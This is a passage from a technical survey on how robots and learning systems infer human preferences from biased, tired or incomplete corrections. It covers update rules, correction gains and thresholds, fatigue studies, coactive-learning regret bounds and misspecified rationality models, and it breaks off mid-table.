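The one-feature rule that Losey and colleagues propose assumes that the person means to change only one feature at each moment. To find out which, it asks how the robot's best path would change if the weight on a given feature i changed slightly. The answer is a list of numbers, Jᵢ, with one entry for each feature. A perfect correction aimed at feature i would change the features in the direction of Jᵢ. For an actual correction that changes them by ΔΦ, the model assumes

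P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|)

The most likely target is then the feature whose Jᵢ best matches what the person did. Computing every Jᵢ during a push would take too long, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. This reduces the rule to finding the feature that changed most and updating only its weight. The method chooses a feature again at every time step, so the person can correct several features one after another.

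They first tested this on a simulated person who wanted a cup carried closer to the table and didn't care how close it came to them. The simulated person's pushes tended to drift towards their own body. When the robot updated all its weights at once, the simulated person had to correct it during 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. Updating all the weights meant that the early pushes also taught the robot to come closer to the person, who then had to undo this. When the simulated person made no errors, the two methods performed identically.

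Twelve people then tried both methods on a real robot arm that carried a cup to a table. In one task, the arm carried the cup too high but at the correct angle, and in the other, both the height and the angle were wrong. The researchers showed participants the path to aim for and told them which update rule the robot was using.

When both features were wrong, the one-feature rule learned weights closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, it preserved the cup's angle better but was significantly worse at learning the right height. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But the researchers found no significant difference in how long or how hard people pushed. The reduction of about a third seen with the simulated person did not appear with real people, although a study of twelve participants could easily have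 missed a modest reduction.

Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule is most useful when several things are wrong at once. A short calculation may explain the poor result on height. Suppose a small push moves the cup 0.1 closer to the table and makes it 0.2 less upright, with both features scaled from 0 to 1 and a learning rate of 0.5.

| Weight | Change when all weights update | Change when one weight updates |
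|---|---|---|
| Closeness to table | +0.05 | 0 |
| Uprightness of cup | −0.10 | −0.10 |

When the unintended tilt is larger than the intended change in height, the one-feature rule learns only from the tilt. It distorts the weight on uprightness as much as the other method does and learns nothing about height. This is most likely when the height is nearly right and needs only a small push, because a smaller push may not cause proportionally less tilt.

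The simplified rule can also choose the wrong feature when features are linked. Suppose the best way to bring the cup closer to the table also brings it closer to the person, so that J for the table feature is 0.8 for closeness to the table and 0.6 for closeness to the person. J for the person feature is 0 for closeness to the table and 1 for closeness to the person. A push changes the two features by 0.30 and 0.35. The full model gives the table feature a score of 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.45 and the person feature a score of 0.35, so it correctly chooses the table feature. The simplified rule compares only 0.30 with 0.35 and chooses the person feature.

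The choice also depends on how the designer scales the features. If a small tilt counts for as much as a large drop in height, the robot will often conclude that the person wanted to tilt the cup. Losey and colleagues scaled their features to be equally sensitive, but they used only two or three that people could easily understand. With dozens of features, the one that changes the most is more likely to be one the person never thought about.

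The rule does not correct for overshoot, even when it picks the right feature. If someone pushes the cup 1.5 times as far down as they want without tilting it, the robot correctly infers that they care about height but learns from the whole push, including the excess.

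## Fatigue and other changes over a session

The effort model gives each person one effort cost and one correction threshold, but both can change while the person works. *Fatigue* is a change in a person's corrections caused by time spent on the task. A tired person might correct fewer errors or correct each one less completely.

Corrections also become less frequent for other reasons. The machine may improve, leaving less to fix. With practice, the corrector may stop changing things that were already right. They may also lower their standards, or come to trust the machine and check it less closely.

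A falling edit rate can't tell these apart. Imagine that someone checks 100 outputs in the first hour and edits 50 of them, then edits only 40 out of 100 in the last hour. Here are three ways this could happen:

| | Wrong outputs | Needed corrections | Unnecessary corrections | Total edits | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 40 | 32 | 18 | 50 | 8 |
| Last hour, better machine | 20 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 4 |
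| Last hour, more practised corrector | 40 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 8 |
| Last hour, tired corrector | 40 | 24 | 16 | 40 | 16 |

Lower standards or growing trust could produce the same numbers as tiredness. But a tired person should recover after a night's sleep, while changes in trust or standards can carry over to the next day.

### Eighteen months of edited outlines

Radiotherapy staff outline healthy organs as well as the target, so that treatment can spare them. At Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust in London, software draws these outlines and about 40 staff correct them. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's outlines with the approved ones for 1,255 patients over 18 months.

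At first, staff left 21.5% of the outlines exactly as the software had drawn them. After about two months, the share settled at around 40%. Part of the rise came from a better match between the software's outlines and the hospital's practice. Staff changed how they outlined the top of the thigh bone, the hospital set the software to draw the spinal cord 1 mm wider, and the vendor improved one of the heart outlines. Without these three structures, the share still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%.

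Tiredness during a shift can't easily explain a change that lasted more than a year. The staff gave two other reasons. The software followed the guidelines closely, which had made the department's own practice more uniform. The staff had also stopped adjusting parts of an outline that wouldn't affect the treatment, such as stretches of the spinal canal far from the target.

The size of the edits fits the second reason. Mason and colleagues also scored how much of each organ's surface stayed within 3 mm of the software's version. Excluding the same three structures, the average score hardly changed over the 18 months. It should have risen if staff had stopped making large corrections, so most of the edits that disappeared were probably small, as would happen with a higher correction threshold. Staff hadn't stopped checking altogether, since over the whole audit they edited 90% of rectum outlines,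 compared with 17% of spinal canal outlines.

Mason and colleagues don't know whether staff changed their practice deliberately or gradually came to rely on the software, and they think both are likely. If staff have adopted the software's conventions, what they want has changed, and a learner can treat an unedited outline as approval. If they are ignoring harmless errors, an unedited outline is poor evidence of where they think the boundary belongs.

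In *ESR Essentials* practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025) advise tracking both a model's overlap score and the time radiologists spend adjusting its outlines. If the score rises for the same model while adjustment time falls, radiologists may be relying on the model too much.

Following a single model rules out the explanation that the model improved. But when the score compares the model's outlines with people's corrected versions, it is closely linked to editing time, because someone who edits less will usually finish sooner and end up closer to the model. The London staff could have triggered this warning even if every edit they stopped making was unnecessary. To find out whether people are missing real errors, a hospital would need some outlines that staff had drawn without the software,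 which Mason and colleagues suggest requiring from time to time.

### Long labelling jobs

Annotation projects can last for weeks, so they are a natural place to look for fatigue. But most of the evidence is about people who label or rate texts, not people who correct a machine.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who gave each of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, one of five sentiment labels, such as positive or neutral. Over about ten weeks, the students' agreement with each other fell from 0.92 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Runs of the same label also became more common, especially for two of the students. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the students had begun labelling automatically.

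The runs are weak evidence of that. Their average length rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9. In the finished dataset, 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. That mix in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. An annotator who came to see 60% of tweets as neutral and 30% as negative would average about 1.85, even if they read every tweet carefully.

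Speed doesn't explain the decline either. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but they had stopped speeding up by the time agreement dropped most sharply. The best predictor was the time between their labels for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, so the students spread them over more days. Fatigue and scheduling therefore changed together. Students who labelled a tweet within the same minute might also have been sitting together and talking about it, although Abdulmumin and colleagues describe them as working independently.

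A better test is to show people the same item twice without telling them, because the item can't have become easier or harder. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used 80 hidden repeats to check two annotators who judged whether contrasting phrases in research papers were annoying. They kept their original label for 61 and 67 of the repeats. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was steady after the first fifth of the work. The other's rate for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% to 10.0%, but the rise came between two batches labelled on different days, and the annotator's overall rate was flat within each batch. Fatigue should build up within a batch, so it seems more likely that the annotator's standard changed.

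People who judge the output of language models are inconsistent even without a long session. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. Researchers could attribute a change in judgments over a session to fatigue only if it were larger than this inconsistency alone would produce.

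In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), the quality of judgements fell by 0.08 per hour when people chose between two responses, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale and by 0.03 with a new method that the paper promotes. But each method had only five annotators, so one or two people who tired easily could account for the differences.

Other researchers use pace as a check. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tracked how long people took to compare each of 60 pairs of stories, and kept the data from one unusually fast rater partly because that person's pace stayed steady. But a steady pace isn't a sufficient check, since agreement in the Setswana data collapsed after the pace had levelled off.

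### Tired arms and practised eyes

Pushing a robot arm for an hour should tire people more than clicking on labels. Citing earlier work, Tuma, Monetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* that long sessions of guiding a robot by hand make demonstrations worse and less consistent. Their own experiment measured effort. Sixteen people traced a rectangle with the arm and swung it between two boxes in time with a metronome. They used about 10% less energy when the arm actively helped than when it only supported its own weight, with savings of about 5% for tracing and 16% for the fast swings. But each round of swings lasted 30 seconds, so the experiment can't show how people's movements change after an hour.

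*Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023) describes signs of fatigue and frustration, including sighing and frequent changes of posture. A robot could monitor for these signs, though a sigh may only mean that the current movement is awkward.

The Yale robot study provides evidence against a simple decline over the session. Wang and colleagues found that people missed more of the necessary corrections in the first half than in the second (p = 0.0095). The doubts about the paper's labels apply here too, and the comparison may instead be of the share of uncorrected attempts that would have failed. Because the researchers had spread the planned failures across the session, either measure suggests that more failures went uncorrected early on.

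Practice is the obvious explanation. People had to learn how the arm moved and how early they could tell where it was going. Annotators in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) similarly got faster over roughly the first 25 tweets. People in the Yale study were also still working out how good their robot was. When Wang and colleagues left out the early attempts, they no longer found a significant difference between the two robots in how often an uncorrected attempt would have failed.

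Fatigue may still have been present but mattered less than practice. The participants expected a bonus for each success, and the results might differ over a full working day. But a learner that gave people's input less weight as the session went on would have discounted the half in which they were more reliable.

### What the person saw and did before

Some changes depend on what came earlier in the session, regardless of fatigue. One is a bias towards familiar movements. Marinovic, Poh and colleagues (2017), in *Action history influences subsequent movement via two distinct processes*, had people press with the wrist in the direction of a target. Most targets were close to one direction, but occasional ones were up to 60° away. When people saw the target only 150 milliseconds before they had to move, they veered towards the usual direction, and the error grew by about 0.56° for each degree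 between that direction and the target. With 500 milliseconds to prepare, this trend almost disappeared.

Marinovic and colleagues conclude that people prepare in advance for the movement they expect, and that repetition leaves a separate bias that doesn't depend on preparation time. Someone who has pushed a robot arm down 20 times may therefore start to push it down when it needs to go sideways. This should mostly affect snap reactions, since a person who has watched the arm for several seconds has had time to prepare.

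Judgements can also shift away from what came before, which is called a *contrast effect*. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020), 900 people watched software agents play Atari video games and rated them from 1 to 5. Compared with people who saw an agent of middling skill first, those who had just seen a poor agent rated the middling one higher, and those who had just seen an excellent agent rated it lower. This happened in all three games. Fatigue can't be the cause, because people had watched only one other video.

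If people judge a learning robot against its own best performance, they will become harder to please as it improves. Ramesh and colleagues simulated this by training agents on four games and shrinking the rewards as each agent's best score rose. In the worst cases, the final score in Breakout fell from 24.2 to 0.4 or less. Multiplying every reward by the same constant wouldn't change which behaviour is best, but when the multiplier shrinks during training, an agent receives less for a move than it used to and may treat a good move as a mistake.

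The 98% figure depends heavily on the formula. When rewards shrank linearly and only once, halfway through training, agents in all four games scored higher than they did with the true rewards. The experiments with people measured how they rated a single video after one other video, so they don't show which formula, if any, describes a real trainer.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed a contrast effect in their own scoring. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator tended to score the next ones as less subjective. The paper compares this to order effects that Beck and colleagues reported in 2024 in labels for hate speech and offensive language. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which keeps such effects from always falling on the same texts. Corrections to a learning robot can't be shuffled this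 way, because the robot's later behaviour depends on the earlier corrections.

People also change the kind of feedback they give. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024), 62 people watched videos of a robot arm making a salad, sometimes with mistakes such as adding dishwasher pods. After a mistake, people commented on a shorter stretch of the video than after a success. Those who could either rate the robot or tell it how to move were more likely to instruct it after a mistake and rate it after a success. Those who typed their feedback wrote more about mistakes.

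People's feedback also depended on the kind of mistake. More people answered only "bad" to the dishwasher pod error than to the others, and one explained that the problem was "not about movements". The robot in the videos wasn't learning, but if people respond the same way to a robot that is, their feedback will become shorter and less specific as the robot improves. A learning system could easily misclassify this as fatigue or loss of interest.

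### When effort cost rises during a session

If someone's effort cost doubles from λ = 1 to λ = 2 during a session, their correction gain falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Early on, the robot carries a mug 12 cm too high, and the person lowers it by 6 cm. Later, the robot carries the mug 12 cm too close to a laptop, and the person moves it only 4 cm further away, even though they care equally about both errors and want both completely fixed.

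A learner that assumes a constant gain of 0.5 will infer the right height but infer that the person wants only 8 cm more space around the laptop. Similarly, if both features have the same scale, the update rule for physical corrections raises the weight on distance from the laptop by only two thirds as much as the weight on height, as if the person cared less about the laptop. If the robot had made the two errors in the opposite order, it would have inferred that the same person cared less about height.

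The correction threshold also rises. With a fixed effort of 2, it goes from 2 to about 2.45, so the person would correct an error of 2.2 at the start of the session but ignore it at the end.

Collecting more corrections doesn't help if the tasks always come in the same order. A better schedule is height, laptop, laptop, height. If the gain falls steadily from 0.50 to 0.44, 0.39 and 0.33, it averages about 0.415 for both features. The learner will still underestimate how far the person wants each feature to change, but by the same amount for both.

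## How a biased correction becomes a wrong goal

One biased correction can lead to very different goals, depending on how the learner interprets it. Suppose a robot carries a mug at 20 cm and the person wants it at 10 cm. With a correction gain of 0.3, the average for the physicians who corrected bladder outlines, the person lowers the mug by 3 cm of the 10 cm needed, to 17 cm.

A *copying learner* treats 17 cm as the ideal. A *preference learner* infers only that 17 cm is better than 20 cm. A *rescaling learner* assumes that people remove a fixed share of each error, so it divides the 3 cm correction by that share to estimate how far they wanted the mug to move.

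### Copying the correction

On the next trip, the copying learner carries the mug at 17 cm. The person still finds it too high, removes 30% of the remaining error, and does the same on each later trip.

| Corrections so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (cm) | 10 | 7 | 4.9 | 3.43 | 2.40 |

After n corrections the error is 10 × 0.7ⁿ cm, which falls below 1 mm after the thirteenth. Someone with a gain of 1 would have needed only one correction. So a constant gain below 1 slows learning, but the robot still reaches the right height if the person keeps correcting it.

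A correction threshold leaves a lasting error. If the person ignores errors below 3 cm, they stop after the fourth correction, which leaves an error of 2.40 cm, and the robot carries the mug at 12.4 cm from then on. If it had started 10 cm too low instead, it would have ended at 7.6 cm. The remaining error is always on the side where the robot started, so the same person can teach two robots heights almost 5 cm apart.

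The error also becomes permanent if the person always stops a fixed distance short, as they would if effort increased linearly with distance. Someone who stops 2 cm short brings the mug to 12 cm with one correction and never moves it again.

Annotators often correct each output only once. A program that trains on a thousand outlines, each with 70% of the original error left, will learn to make 70% of that error. To reduce the error further, its developers would have to retrain it and ask people to correct the new outlines.

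*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) tested correction thresholds in simulation. A small robot car followed set paths through simulated homes, choosing at each step among 64 movements. The teachers were programs, so the researchers knew their goals exactly. A teacher corrected the car only when its choice was worse than the best one by more than a fixed amount, and the car learned nothing from uncorrected choices.

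One teacher wanted the car to avoid stairs and chairs. The researchers tested five thresholds between 0 and 1, with ten runs for each. As the threshold rose, the teacher made fewer corrections, and the car stopped avoiding the stairs and chairs and just followed its path. But in another home, where the teacher cared about doors, the car learned almost perfectly with a threshold of 1. A likely explanation is that the car doesn't learn a preference when ignoring it rarely makes any one step worse by more than the threshold, even if the harm adds up over the whole trip.

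A copying learner does much worse if it keeps its old corrections. Suppose it stores each corrected height as an example of the ideal and carries the mug at their average. Without a threshold, its errors after each of the first four corrections are 7, 5.95, 5.36 and 4.95 cm, and it is still 1.9 cm off after 100. The learner gives the early corrections as much weight as the later ones, even though they were only steps towards the ideal.

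*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* compared a learner that treated every correction as an optimal demonstration and retrained on all of them with a preference learner that made one small update after each correction. Experts had rated possible robot paths from 1 to 5. The researchers scored each learner by comparing the rating of its top-ranked path with that of the best path available, with 1 as a perfect score. Averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, the preference learner scored 0.89 on grocery-checkout tasks and 0.85 on household tasks, while the learner that assumed optimal corrections scored 0.45 and 0.54. On the grocery tasks, the latter did worse than a set of hand-written rules, which scored 0.57.

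The paper attributes the gap to the contradictory examples that this learner accumulated. But the two learners also used different training methods, so how they interpreted corrections may not explain all of it.

### Treating the correction as an improvement

From the first correction, the preference learner draws the weaker but true conclusion that the ideal height is below 18.5 cm, halfway between the two heights.

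Shivaswamy and Joachims's *coactive learning* framework turns such comparisons into a goal. Its basic algorithm, the preference perceptron, uses the same weight update as the rule for physical corrections. Suppose the learner starts with a model in which the person's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the error, and only has to find the ideal height. With suitably scaled features, the update then moves the estimate exactly as far as the person moved the mug. The robot goes to 17 cm, then 14.9 cm, as the copying learner did. But the preference learner never treated 17 cm as ideal, so the later corrections don't contradict the earlier ones.

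The algorithm's guarantee also covers people who sometimes fail to improve the output. In round t, the machine presents yₜ, the person returns ȳₜ, and the best possible output is yₜ*. U is the person's utility, a weighted sum of features. Feedback is *α-informative* if

U(ȳₜ) − U(yₜ) ≥ α(U(yₜ*) − U(yₜ)) − ξₜ

Here α (alpha, unrelated to the learning rate in the robot's update rule) is the share of the available improvement that a correction captures, between 0 and 1. The slack ξₜ (xi) is the amount by which a particular correction falls short of that share, and it is zero if the correction doesn't fall short. *Regret* is the gap in utility between the best output and the one the machine presented. After T rounds,

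average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖/(α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σξₜ

R is an upper limit on the length of an output's feature vector, and ‖w*‖ is the length of the person's true weight vector.

Undercorrection lowers α. In the mug example, with utility equal to minus the squared error, the first correction raises utility from −100 to −49. This is 51% of the available improvement, so α is 0.51. In general α = g(2 − g), where g is the gain, so α stays constant across rounds if the gain does. Without a threshold, the regret over all rounds adds up to 100 + 49 + 24 + …, or about 196. A person with a gain of 1 would have a total regret of 100, all from the first trip. The first total is 1/α times the second, and undercorrection raises the bound by the same factor.

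Missed corrections count toward ξ. Once the person stops correcting at 2.40 cm, each trip could still improve by 5.76, but they make none of that improvement. The definition then requires ξₜ to be at least 0.51 × 5.76 = 2.94 on every such trip. Dividing by α gives 5.76 again, so the second term of the bound approaches 5.76 and stays there however long the robot works. This equals the person's lasting dissatisfaction with a mug at 12.4 cm. Unnecessary corrections also count toward ξ, because they worsen an output that had no room to improve.

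The proof rests on two facts about the learned weights, which start at zero:

1. **The weights can't grow quickly.** The machine always presents the output that scores highest under its current weights, so the corrected output never scores higher under those weights. The update therefore never points in the direction the weights already favour. This limits the growth in their squared length to 4R² per round, so after T rounds their length is at most 2R√T.
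2. **Every improvement pushes the weights towards the person's.** If w is the learned weight vector, each correction raises the product w* · w by exactly the utility it adds. After T rounds, this product equals the total improvement the person has made.

The inner product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the person's total improvement is at most 2R‖w*‖√T. If the machine's outputs stayed bad, the total improvement from someone who always captured a share α of what was available would grow in proportion to T and eventually exceed this limit. Substituting the definition of α-informative feedback and dividing by αT gives the bound.

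Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the effect of α with simulated users. In a web-search task, regret was higher at α = 0.1 than at α = 1, but by much less than a factor of ten, because the simulated user went down the list of results until they found a set that met the share set by α, and that set often exceeded it. In another test, the simulated users followed human relevance ratings, which no weighted sum of the features could reproduce exactly. Regret then levelled off above zero, as the ξ term allows.

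### Matching the person without satisfying them

The researchers also proved that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Their example introduces a new feature in every round, so what the learner finds out in one round never helps in later ones. When the number of features is fixed, newer methods do much better. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that recommends an action and then sees what the person chooses. If the person always chooses the best action, total regret grows only with the logarithm of T, whereas the older bound on average regret allows a total that grows with √T.

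When people choose badly, the limit rises with the square root of the total utility they gave up by not choosing the best action. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) obt
ained the same kind of guarantee with a single, faster algorithm. The latest result, in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026), removes the limit's dependence on T when people choose perfectly.

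However, these three bounds measure regret against what the person did rather than what would have been best for them. When the mug is at 12.4 cm, the person stops correcting it, so their choice matches the robot's and this kind of regret is zero on every trip. Regret against the ideal height still grows by 5.76 per trip. A guarantee against the ideal has to add the person's whole cumulative shortfall, which keeps growing for a person with a threshold.

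Counting corrections can be misleading in the same way. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, modelled an expert who improves a solution through small changes and stops when no change would add at least κ (kappa) in utility. They proved that the basic coactive algorithm keeps the average number of changes per problem below

2R‖w*‖/(κ√T)

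They also tried multiplying each update by the number of changes the expert had made. This puts a fixed limit on the expert's total work, however many problems they see. In simulations, the method saved the most work on path planning and on finding a route for one travelling salesperson. It did worst on a version with four salespeople and no noise, possibly because it gave too much weight to the first few problems, which needed the most changes.

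Both limits fall as κ rises. Someone who corrects only when the improvement is large does less work but may end up with worse solutions. In the mug example, the person makes four corrections and then stops, so a developer who judged the robot by its correction rate would think it had learned perfectly.

### Dividing by an assumed gain

The rescaling learner tries to undo the bias. It assumes a gain ĝ ("g-hat") and estimates the ideal as

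x0 + (x1 − x0)/ĝ

where x0 is the machine's output and x1 the corrected one. With ĝ = 0.3, the 3 cm correction implies a 10 cm error, and the robot moves the mug straight to 10 cm. One correction is enough, and the person's threshold never comes into play.

If the true gain is g, a person facing an error e moves the output by g × e, and the learner moves it by g × e/ĝ. The new error is therefore

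e(1 − g/ĝ)

The table gives this multiplier for several combinations. A negative value means that the robot ends up on the other side of the ideal.

| True gain | Assumed gain 0.3 | Assumed gain 0.65 | Assumed gain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −2.33 | −0.54 | 0 |

A learner that assumes a gain of 1 when the true gain is 0.3 progresses as slowly as the copying learner. The opposite mistake is much worse. If the learner assumes 0.3 and the person corrects exactly, the error goes from 10 cm to −23.3, 54.4 and −127 cm. After the first correction, the robot would try to carry the mug 13 cm below the table, and each further correction would make the next attempt worse.

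The error shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. For a positive gain, this means that g/ĝ must be less than 2, or

ĝ > g/2

A learner can overestimate the gain by any amount and still converge, though perhaps very slowly. If it assumes a gain between half the true value and the true value, it overshoots the ideal each time, but by less and less. If it assumes half the true gain or less, it never settles.

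Assuming a low gain is risky when people's gains differ. A value of 0.3 suits the average physician in the bladder study, but makes learning unstable for anyone with a gain of 0.6 or more. If the gain is known only to lie between 0.3 and 1, assuming 0.65 gives the best worst case, in which each correction reduces the error by 46%.

Many learners assume a gain implicitly. A learner that moves its estimate by *a* times each correction in effect assumes a gain of 1/*a*. A small learning rate *a* is therefore the same as a high assumed gain, which is safe but slow.

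Even the copying learner, which assumes a gain of 1, can fail to settle when people overshoot. In the earlier example, a person steering an arm at 10 cm per second through a 0.4-second delay went 4 cm too far whatever the distance. If the mug started 10 cm too high, their corrections would leave it 4 cm too low, then 4 cm too high, and so on. They would move the mug 8 cm to correct a 4 cm error, a gain of exactly 2, which is the limit for a learner that assumes 1.

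Rescaling also magnifies accidents. With an assumed gain of 0.3, a 1 cm slip of the hand moves the estimate by 3.3 cm.

A small mistake in the assumed gain can become permanent if the person ignores errors below some threshold. In the original example, with a true gain of 0.3 and a threshold of 3 cm, a learner that assumes a gain of 0.4 leaves the mug 2.5 cm too high after one correction, and a learner that assumes 0.25 leaves it 2 cm too low. Both errors are below the threshold, so the person corrects neither, and the mug can stay on either side of the correct height.

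### When one fix is easier than another

So far the robot has had to learn only one number. When it has to learn weights for several features, unequal gains also distort their relative weights, as happened when a person's corrections took more effort in the second of two tasks.

Suppose the mug is 10 cm too high and also 10 cm too close to a laptop, and the person cares equally about both. Lowering the arm is easy, so they correct the height with a gain of 0.9 and lower the mug by 9 cm. Moving the arm sideways means pushing against a stiff joint, so they correct the distance with a gain of 0.3 and move the mug 3 cm away from the laptop. If both features have the same scale, the update rule for physical corrections raises the weight on height three times as much as the weight on distance from the laptop, as if the person cared more about height.

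The wrong weights affect choices the person never corrected. Suppose the robot later considers a path that is 2 cm better on height but 4 cm worse on distance from the laptop. Someone who cares equally about both would reject it. A robot that gives height a weight of 3 and distance a weight of 1 scores the path 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2 points higher and takes it.

More corrections can reduce the distortion. If the robot adopts each corrected position and the person has no threshold, the height is almost right after one round, and most later corrections move the mug away from the laptop. After four rounds, the person has moved the mug a total of 10 cm in height and 7.6 cm away from the laptop, so the ratio of the two has fallen from 3 to 1.3. The distortion is worst when the robot learns from very few corrections or the person stops early.

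Weighting each update by the person's effort, as Goetschalckx and colleagues did, could also help. In the quadratic effort model, the effort penalty is 9 for lowering the mug and 21 for moving it sideways. Multiplying each movement by its penalty gives 81 and 63, again a ratio of 1.3. But a robot can't easily measure how much effort the person feels, and it would learn nothing from a correction that took no effort.

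More corrections don't help if the gain depends on the direction of the error and the robot's movements vary. Suppose the mug ends up 5 cm above the robot's intended height on half its trips and 5 cm below on the other half. The person lowers the arm with a gain of 0.9 but raises it with a gain of 0.3 because lifting is tiring. After each trip, the robot shifts its intended height by as much as the person moved the mug.

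If the intended height is ideal, a high trip leads to a correction of 4.5 cm down and a low trip to one of only 1.5 cm up, so the intended height drifts downwards. The drift stops once the intended height is 2.5 cm too low, because high trips are then 2.5 cm above the ideal and low trips 7.5 cm below it, and both lead to corrections of 2.25 cm, in opposite directions. The average error stays at 2.5 cm, even though the person corrects every error they see, always in the right direction.

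### How the effort term disappears

The effort penalty in Losey and colleagues' model drops out of their update rule partly because it doesn't depend on the goal. That isn't the full explanation, because the denominator of the Boltzmann formula depends on both the goal and the effort cost.

The mug example is simple enough to solve exactly. With β = 1, the probability that a person with ideal x* moves the mug from x0 to x1 is

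P(x1 | x*) = exp(−(x* − x1)² − λ(x1 − x0)²) / Z(x*)

Z(x*) adds up the same exponential over every height the person could have chosen. When the ideal is far from x0, every option either leaves a large error or takes a lot of effort, so Z is small. Working out the sum gives

Z(x*) ∝ exp(−λ(x* − x0)²/(1 + λ))

Dividing by Z leaves a bell curve for x1, centred on the point where someone with a gain of 1/(1 + λ) would stop. The ideal that makes the observed correction most probable is then

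x* = x0 + (1 + λ)(x1 − x0)

This is the rescaling learner with ĝ = 1/(1 + λ). A gain of 0.3 corresponds to λ = 2.33, so the 3 cm correction gives an estimate of 20 − 3.33 × 3 = 10 cm, the true ideal.

To save time, Losey and colleagues approximate this sum using only the reward of the robot's own planned path. In the mug example, this replaces Z with exp(−(x* − x0)²), which no longer contains λ. The only part of the log-probability that still depends on the goal is

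2x*(x1 − x0)

This keeps growing as x* moves further in the direction of the correction, so on its own it would push the estimate towards infinity. The learner's prior, a bell curve around its old estimate, holds it back. If α is now the variance of that prior, the result is

x* = x0 + 2α(x1 − x0)

The same α is the learning rate in Losey and colleagues' update rule. The designer chooses it, and it has the same function as λ in the exact solution. In this example, α = 0.5 gives the copying learner, and α = 1.67 would exactly compensate for a gain of 0.3.

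Losey and colleagues tested their approximations on a simulated point robot. The approximate learner had a regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a fuller solution, a difference they considered negligible next to the benefit of learning at all. But the fuller solution had to choose between only two possible goals, so the test couldn't show whether the approximate learner's estimates fall short by a consistent amount.

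A single learning rate also can't suit features that take different amounts of effort to correct. With gains of 0.9 for height and 0.3 for distance from the laptop, the right values of α would be 0.56 and 1.67. If the designer used 1.67 for both, the robot would get the right distance from the laptop after one correction, but each correction to the height would double the error and reverse its direction.

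## What experiments and theorems say about assuming the wrong rationality

A learner that takes one of the corrections in the mug example at face value ends up 7 cm from what the person wants. Researchers have studied this problem more generally by giving learners wrong models of many kinds of biased behaviour. Most used demonstrations or comparisons, so their results apply to corrections partly by analogy.

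### Short-sighted people

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases and known goals, then checked what a learner inferred from their demonstrations. They built each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, which describes how a rational agent plans:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. For each action a, the sum runs over the states s′ that might come next, weighted by their probability P. Each term adds the immediate reward r to the value of what follows, which γ (gamma) discounts slightly. A rational agent takes the action with the highest total.

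| Part of the equation changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | Boltzmann rationality, where better actions are only more probable |
| The probabilities P | Optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control over chance events |
| The reward r | Giving losses and gains different weight ("prospect bias") |
| Adding present and future reward | Caring mainly about the most intense moment ("extremal bias") |
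| γ, or the number of steps planned | Short-sightedness |

One test world is a frozen lake of 5 × 5 squares. A walker slips sideways on a fifth of moves, loses 10 points for falling into a hole, and earns between 0 and 4 points at each of two reward squares. The learner must infer the two rewards from the walker's path.

Suppose the distant square is worth 4. A rational walker takes a detour around the hole to reach it whether the nearer square is worth 0 or 1, so the learner can't tell which from the path. A walker who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer square if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so a learner that knows the walker is short-sighted can infer the nearer square's value from the path.

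If the learner doesn't know that the walker plans at most four steps ahead, the same path misleads it. The walker goes to the nearer square because the distant one is more than four steps away, but a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearer square must be worth almost as much as the distant one.

A simplified calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose the learner knows that the distant square is worth 4 and considers the values 0 to 4 equally likely for the nearer one, which is really worth 1. The walker goes to the nearer square. Ignoring slips and distance, the learner would reach these conclusions:

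| Value of nearer square | Before seeing the path | Short-sighted model | Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | Boltzmann, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
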